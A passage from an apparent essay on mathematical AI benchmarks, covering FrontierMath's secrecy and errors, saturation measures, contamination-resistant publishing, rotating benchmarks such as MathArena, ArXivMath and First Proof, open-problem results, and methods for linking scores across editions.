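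Anthropic's Fable 5 led the rankings in June 2026, and its scores are the best evidence that access to the problems did not cause the rise. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has exclusive access to the material it funded, so Anthropic should have had neither the questions nor the solutions. For every company except OpenAI, at least, secrecy rules out the simplest explanation for a high score, which is that the company had access to the problems.

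Keeping a question secret does not rule out remembered methods, because the idea that solves it may be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Epoch AI allows models to look up mathematics papers, as mathematicians do, but this was a different achievement from the one the author meant to test. A contributor told Son and colleagues that a single specialised paper could once be turned into a hard problem, but that this works less well now that models are better at finding papers. Hard problems increasingly have to combine ideas from several papers.

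Astra solved the last remaining Tier 4 problem in September 2026. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, had seen earlier models look for numerical shortcuts. He found Astra's solution quite close to his own, 量子位 reports. Rehearsing a method for all of Tier 4 would be much harder than for the MuSR mysteries, since each Tier 4 author drew on a different area of research.

Results on open problems provide further evidence, because there is no known solution for a model to memorise. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. Levent Alpöge presented the counterexample in July 2026 and said he had found it using Fable 5. This makes it much more believable that Fable 5's FrontierMath scores reflect real mathematical ability.

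Adamczewski and Bloom also tested five AI systems on 68 open problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for interest and difficulty. The systems had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four solved none. This doesn't show that Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 overstated its ability, because a mathematician had already solved each Tier 4 problem within weeks, while nobody had solved any of the Erdős problems.

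Epoch AI can publish the Erdős problems because they have no answers to leak. Each problem loses that protection as soon as somebody publishes a solution.

### When the best models score alike

Astra's score leaves little room for later models to do better on Tier 4. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They chose 60 text benchmarks, mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and measured how well each could separate the five best models.

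Saturation, in their definition, means that the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest that anyone has observed. They first estimate the standard error of each score s as

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n),

where n is the number of items. The usual formula divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root, because the sizes of their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise seem extremely precise. They then calculate

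R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²) and S = exp(−R²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores. S is 1 if the two are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. With 400 items and scores of 94% and 90%, the standard error of the gap is about 0.086. R is then 0.47, and S is about 0.80. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated if S is at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60.

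That count depends heavily on the square root. If the formula used all 400 items, the same two scores would give an S of about 0.01. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this on their data, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Top scores of 14% and 10% on 400 items give an S of 0.86, although the models fail on most of the test. Akhtar and colleagues prefer the word "stagnation" for a benchmark on which the best models have similar scores but are still far from the ceiling. They admit that stagnation is often hard to tell from saturation, since they use the best score so far as their estimate of the ceiling.

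Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, with a share of 54.5% among those more than five years old and 42.9% among those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors. The result for the number of items is partly built into S, because having more items reduces the standard error, which lowers S. The result for age fits the idea that developers gradually adapt their models to a fixed test, but models also improve in general as a test gets older.

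Public benchmarks were no more saturated than private ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not protect a benchmark in the long run. The evidence is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show an effect. Even if none of those four had been saturated, that result would happen by chance about one time in sixteen if secrecy made no difference.

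Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Experts may write harder questions, which models take longer to learn to answer. Akhtar and colleagues caution that the benchmarks in the two groups differ in age, which could explain some of the difference. FrontierMath was written by experts and kept secret, but top scores still rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years.

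Even a large study of private benchmarks would not settle whether secrecy prevents contamination, because a benchmark can saturate without being contaminated. A formula in *The Benchmark Ceiling* separates the two. It gives an item's power to distinguish between the best models as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, whether through leaks or through practice on its format. Secrecy can keep leaks from raising z. But if c rises far above θ, φ becomes very small and the item stops being useful, even if z is zero.

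Akhtar and colleagues point out that it may be good news when the best models all score near the top of a valid benchmark, because they have learned the skill. A contaminated benchmark can still separate models very clearly if some have seen more of the items than others, but the differences in score then reflect that exposure rather than skill.

People also use "saturated" in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model saturates Tier 4, and 量子位 reports that Epoch AI called the tier saturated once models had between them solved every problem. It also gives GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 83.0%. If Sol were the fifth-best model, S would be only about 0.44, which Akhtar and colleagues would call moderate. Tier 4 could then still distinguish between the best models, though better models would have little room to score higher.

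### What outsiders cannot check

FrontierMath's errors remained in the benchmark for 19 months. According to 量子位, OpenAI found more errors than expected during its own testing. Epoch AI then had two AI models flag suspicious problems and mathematicians review them one by one. Apart from Epoch AI and its reviewers, hardly anyone except OpenAI could have noticed the errors, since OpenAI was the only developer with the questions and solutions.

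In the meantime, the errors misled people about what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examined how many problems models could solve with repeated attempts. GPT-5 solved 29% of Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run and 46% over 32 runs, with smaller gains each time the number of runs doubled. Across all models, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI later found errors in about 43% of the original problems in these tiers, so the faulty problems must have accounted for some of the models' apparent limit. The match between the 57% solved and the roughly 57% without errors is probably partly coincidence.

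Publishing the questions does not guarantee that anyone will find the errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, though any programmer could have checked its items during that time.

Outsiders also cannot reproduce scores on a secret test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly changed the FrontierMath Tier 4 scores it listed for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which made Astra's lead look larger. If the benchmark had been public, anyone with access to the models could have rerun them to check the figures, but readers had to rely on Epoch AI or OpenAI. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the problems call for original ideas or mostly for knowledge of the literature, which greatly affects what the score means.

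*The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes keeping the items secret but publishing the procedures, under independent governance. Readers would know who wrote and reviewed the questions, how the scoring works and who has access. FrontierMath's contributors would then have known about OpenAI's role from the start, but the errors would have been revealed only if the independent body also checked the problems. The paper argues that private producers spend too little on such work because they receive only part of the benefit of a reliable benchmark. It relies on data from micro1, a company that supplies expert labour for AI work and would presumably gain from more spending on experts. In October 2026 Epoch AI started auditing benchmark quality in its Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on the subject. Auditing a secret benchmark requires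 the owner's permission.

Son and colleagues are keeping SOOHAK's problems secret for now and testing models on request. They plan to publish all the problems in late 2026, which will let researchers check the questions behind the earlier scores but also let developers train on those problems.

### Publishing questions in a form that resists training

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing questions that a model can answer but cannot learn from. Their method relies on the fact that training requires the text itself, token by token, while answering requires only the numbers the model computed as it read the question. The model keeps most of these numbers in its key-value cache and can write its answer from them without going back to the text.

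The examiner would therefore run each question through a widely used model and publish the resulting numbers with the correct answer in plain text. Because every model represents text differently, a tester would need to convert the numbers for each new model. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest doing this with a linear map calculated from the two models' parameters. The tester could reuse the same map for other benchmarks. They estimate that a compressed version of MMLU would take about 3.7 gigabytes.

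The conversion has to be very accurate, or a model will get questions wrong because it received them garbled. The method also needs changes before it can handle tasks with several rounds of interaction, such as tool use. And the method may not keep the questions secret. Researchers have already recovered text from some models' caches, and Al-Lawati and colleagues propose adding noise to make this harder. But a model that understands a question well enough to answer it can probably also repeat it if someone adds a request to do so, and a developer could then train on the repeated text.

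If these difficulties can be overcome, anyone with access to a model's internals could reproduce its score without trusting the examiner. But people still couldn't read the questions, so mistakes like those in FrontierMath would be just as hard to find.

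## Replacing the problems regularly

Examiners can publish their questions instead of keeping them secret, and use new ones in the next round. Each question is new only briefly, but that is enough if the examiners test the models before anyone can train on it. Outsiders can check the questions for mistakes afterwards, which hardly anyone could do with FrontierMath. The new questions can come from annual competitions, recent material collected on a schedule, or unpublished or unfinished research.

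### Competitions scored on release

MathArena, the project that compared the 2024 and 2025 AIME, started with competitions that were being held anyway. Its 2025 calendar ran from the AIME in February to the Putnam competition in December. Balunovic and colleagues tested models within a few days of each contest, often within hours. Developers need much longer than that to train a model on new text. MathArena's public leaderboard marks any model released after a contest as possibly contaminated.

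Using competition problems is a cheap way to get good questions, since the organisers write them and check that they are original. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 running more than 50 models. Humanity's Last Exam, a fixed benchmark of very hard questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions.

However, the organisers choose problems that suit human students, and they have no reason to make them harder when AI models improve. Balunovic and colleagues predicted that models might saturate the short-answer contests as early as 2026, and they were right. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT that year. Progress was even faster on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs. The best model released before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% in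 2026. MathArena has now retired all its competition benchmarks.

### Questions replaced on a schedule

MathArena now makes its questions from papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. Its ArXivMath benchmark gets a new edition almost every month, and the team retires each edition after three months. A language model reads the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them. It tries to write one question with a single answer from each remaining paper. It then checks, among other things, that the paper supports the answer and that the question does not give the answer away. A person then reviews the questions. The models being tested have no internet access, because they could otherwise look up the papers.

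An edition takes about $100 in model use and a day of a reviewer's time, plus the cost of testing the models. Even so, Dekoninck and colleagues skipped July 2026 because they lacked the money. The questions also had to get harder. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on research-level questions, according to an earlier abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks*. In August the team began to favour questions that earlier papers had left open, and 25 of that month's 57 questions were of this kind. GPT-6.1 Sol still scored 96.5% on that edition.

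Two older projects have fallen behind their original schedules, at least in public. LiveBench tests models on mathematics, programming and several other subjects, partly with questions from recent competitions, papers and news articles. *LiveBench*, the paper that introduced it, describes a plan to add new questions every month and harder tasks over time. But according to SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, a summary of the project's code repository, the most recent public questions in early 2026 were from November 2024. The maintainers may have newer private questions, which outsiders cannot inspect.

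LiveCodeBench collects problems from three programming contest sites and records the date of each contest, so that testers can select problems newer than a model's training data. systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* lists six releases, which grew from 400 problems to 1,055. As of July 2026, the newest problems were from April 2025, so a model trained on more recent text could have seen all of them. Even for older models, the dates do not fully rule out exposure, because a developer's published cutoff date may apply only to the first stage of training.

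DeepSeek-Coder models did worse on problems that one of the sites, LeetCode, published after August 2023 than on its earlier ones. Their scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, changed much less from month to month. The models had probably seen some of the older LeetCode problems in training, although LeetCode could also have changed its contests around that time.

### First Proof

First Proof is a series of tests built on results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. For the first round, in February 2026, 11 mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that most were lemmas, smaller results needed to prove a larger theorem. The mathematicians published the questions immediately but encrypted the answers. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports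 that AI systems had a week before the answers became readable on 13 February.

Anyone could take part with any AI system, and the organisers did not grade the solutions or check how much people had helped the AI. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best, solving about half of the problems (Skuse, *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*). They did far better than the companies' public models (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

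The second round was stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that they ran four publicly available systems themselves and gave them no human help. The mathematicians who contributed problems could try them on an AI model beforehand only through a service that kept no data. Because of these trials, the organisers discarded two candidate problems whose answers followed quickly from existing papers. At least two experts graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it needed no more than minor corrections.

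| Round | Length of the human proofs | Time allowed | Problems solved, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages or less | About a week | About half, by company systems |
| June 2026 | Up to 8 pages | 24 hours | ProofCouncil 6 or 7, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro 4 or 5 |
| October 2026 | Up to 12 pages | 24 hours | ProofCouncil 9, GPT-6 Astra 7, Humanize 0 |

The June scores are ranges because some solutions were on the border between needing minor and major corrections. ProofCouncil, a program by an academic team, has several companies' models work on a problem together. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), Humanize is built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. At least one system solved seven of the problems in June and all ten in October.

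First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each gave two more correct answers in October than in June. This is weak evidence of progress, because each round has only ten problems. A system that solves 60% of such problems on average would get five or fewer right in 37% of rounds and seven or more in 38%. The organisers also allowed longer proofs in October and began deducting marks for wrong answers.

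The rounds are small because suitable questions are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year, and nobody can reuse them once they are public.

One of the June problems shows that a model can use a published method on an unpublished question. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had earlier proved that a strip of paper can be twisted and joined at its ends to make a Möbius band only if it is more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. The question had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he posed a version about surfaces made of triangles that can stretch and shrink, so that no system could simply quote his theorem.

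Schwartz wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new version fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Several solutions reused his terms and labels without citing him. The systems still had to identify the paper as relevant and rework its steps, but the published proof made the new version much closer to an exercise than the original question had been.

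Other solutions from the same round are better evidence of problem solving. One system's solution to a problem about random differential equations differed from the human proof and impressed the referees.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems, such as the Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom used, go further because they have no known solution, though one may still exist in the literature. Scientific American points out that language models sometimes find a forgotten proof and present it as new, as happened with a result from the start-up Axiom Math.

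Without an official answer, each proof has to be checked. A computer can do this if the proof is written in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote its proofs in Lean. It solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems (2.5%) and proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

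In October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems tried at about 4,000, so about 9% yielded a solution or progress. The manuscripts fully solve 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of those tried, and solve special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays that an unreleased model produced almost all of the results with a single agent and a single prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

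These results are remarkable and very hard to attribute to memorised answers, but they are hard to use as a score. Nobody knows how difficult an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so the 9% rate depends heavily on which 4,000 problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues contrast it with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. As far as anyone can tell, the model did not get worse between the two. The earlier problems may have been easier, or OpenAI may have spent more on each, since it had previously used swarms of 10,000 agents.

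The remaining problems also get harder as models solve the easier ones. Suppose a later model could solve 500 of the original 4,000 problems, or 12.5%, including all 372 from the October release. If testers remove those 372, it can solve only 128 of the remaining 3,628, or 3.5%, so it scores lower than the earlier model despite being better.

Testers could instead keep the solved problems and give every later model credit for them, but a later model may have trained on the published solutions. Skuse reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved one of the 15 questions in Epoch AI's collection of open problems, and that models from two other companies later solved the same question.

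### Comparing one edition with the next

Suppose the best model scores 60% on the first edition of a test, and a year later a new model scores 70% on the second. The new model may be better, or the second edition may be easier.

Examination boards often repeat a few old questions in a new paper to check whether its difficulty has changed. If this year's candidates do as well on the repeated questions as last year's did, but better on the rest, the rest was probably easier. The repeated questions have to stay secret between the two examinations, because candidates who have practised them will look more able than they are, and the board will overestimate how hard the new questions were. This method works poorly for AI benchmarks whose editions are all published, because developers may have trained on the old questions by the time testers repeat them.

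AI testers can also run an unchanged older model on the new edition. Suppose the older model scored 50% on the first edition and 62% on the second. Because the model has not changed, the second edition must be about 12 points easier. The new model's 70% on the second edition therefore corresponds to roughly 58% on the first, which is below the earlier best of 60%.

This calculation goes wrong if the older model had memorised part of the first edition. Suppose that 6 of its 50 points came from remembered answers, and that it would otherwise have scored 44%. (With perfect recall, it would need to have memorised about 11% of the questions.) None of the new questions were in its training data, so its 62% includes no remembered answers. The second edition is then 18 points easier, not 12, and the new model's 70% corresponds to 52% on the first edition. The tester has overstated the new model's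 progress by 6 points. If the earlier best score of 60% was free of recall, the new model is 8 points behind it, not 2.

A tester who still has access to the model that scored 60% can avoid the conversion by running it on the second edition too. This is more reliable, because it compares the two models on the same new questions.

Subtracting points also works badly near the top of the scale. A score of 95% on the second edition would become 83%, although a model that strong would probably lose fewer points on harder questions than an average one. Dekoninck and colleagues use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question separately. The expected score of model m on question q is

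p = σ(α(θ − d)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

where θ is the model's capability, d is the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. In the example, if all the questions in an edition were equally difficult and had the same α, 70% on the second edition would correspond to 59% on the first, and 95% to 92%.

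The editions are linked because many models have taken several of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use a model's actual scores where they have them and the formula only to fill gaps. But the formula has the same weakness as subtraction, because memorised answers make old questions look easier than they were.

One older model is also a shaky link. These are some ArXivMath scores from *Beyond Benchmarks*, in per cent:

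| Model | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 |

All five models did worse in October than in September, so the October edition was probably harder. But a tester who linked the two editions using only Opus 5.5 would put the difference at 2 points, and using only Kimi would put it at 18. Each edition has only about 50 questions, and an average model's score can easily change by 10 points between editions by chance, so rerunning several older models is much safer than relying on one.

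The testing conditions also have to stay the same. MathArena at first let models run code only 20 times on each problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. When the team raised the limit to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Anyone using this model to link results on old and new problems, without noticing the new limit, would have thought the problems had become much easier.

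First Proof has no such link between June and October, because none of the five systems tested in October had been tested in the same form in June. Running ChatGPT-5.5 Pro again would have been cheap, since its June run cost $117. The main difficulty would have been finding experts to grade another ten proofs.

### New questions in a familiar style

New questions prevent answer recall, and this seems to work in MathArena's case. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on editions from before and after the models' release. But this result does not rule out method recall, because developers can practise the style of the questions if it is the same in every edition. For the same reason, a parallel form did not reveal how much pupils had practised for Test B.

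Dekoninck and colleagues tried this, though they aimed to create useful training data. They generated almost 6,000 questions by running their question-writing programs on older papers. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on a larger model's answers and tested it on the April and May editions. Its score on ArXivMath rose by 2.8 percentage points. The early editions had only about 30 questions each, so the gain is fewer than two questions and could be chance.

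The gain was larger on BrokenArXiv, a related benchmark that tests whether models avoid "proving" false statements. On a version where the model only had to say whether a statement was true or false, the score rose by 10.6 points. None of the training questions came from the test, so the model cannot have been recalling answers. Qwen may have become better at judging mathematical claims, or it may have learned to recognise altered theorems, since a language model had written the false statements in these editions by altering true ones. Testing it on false statements from a different source would help to distinguish between these explanations.

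Since August, BrokenArXiv has taken its false statements from conjectures and predictions that recent papers refuted. GPT-6 Astra had already saturated the March edition, which used altered theorems. In 168 responses on the August edition, it never claimed to have proved a false statement. It called the statement false in 77 responses and said it could not prove it in the other 91. So Astra's caution, at least, does not depend on recognising altered theorems.

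Changing the style therefore provides information that new questions in the old style cannot, but it also makes editions harder to compare. Suppose the best score on the first edition is 60%, and an older model scores 50%, with 6 of those points coming from methods it has practiced for that style of question. The second edition has a new style but is equally hard for a model without such practice, so the older model scores 44%. A tester who assumes that the model's ability is unchanged will conclude that the second edition is 6 points harder. If a new model with no practice in either style scores 55%, the tester will convert this to 61% on the first edition, a new record, although the model would have scored 55% there too.
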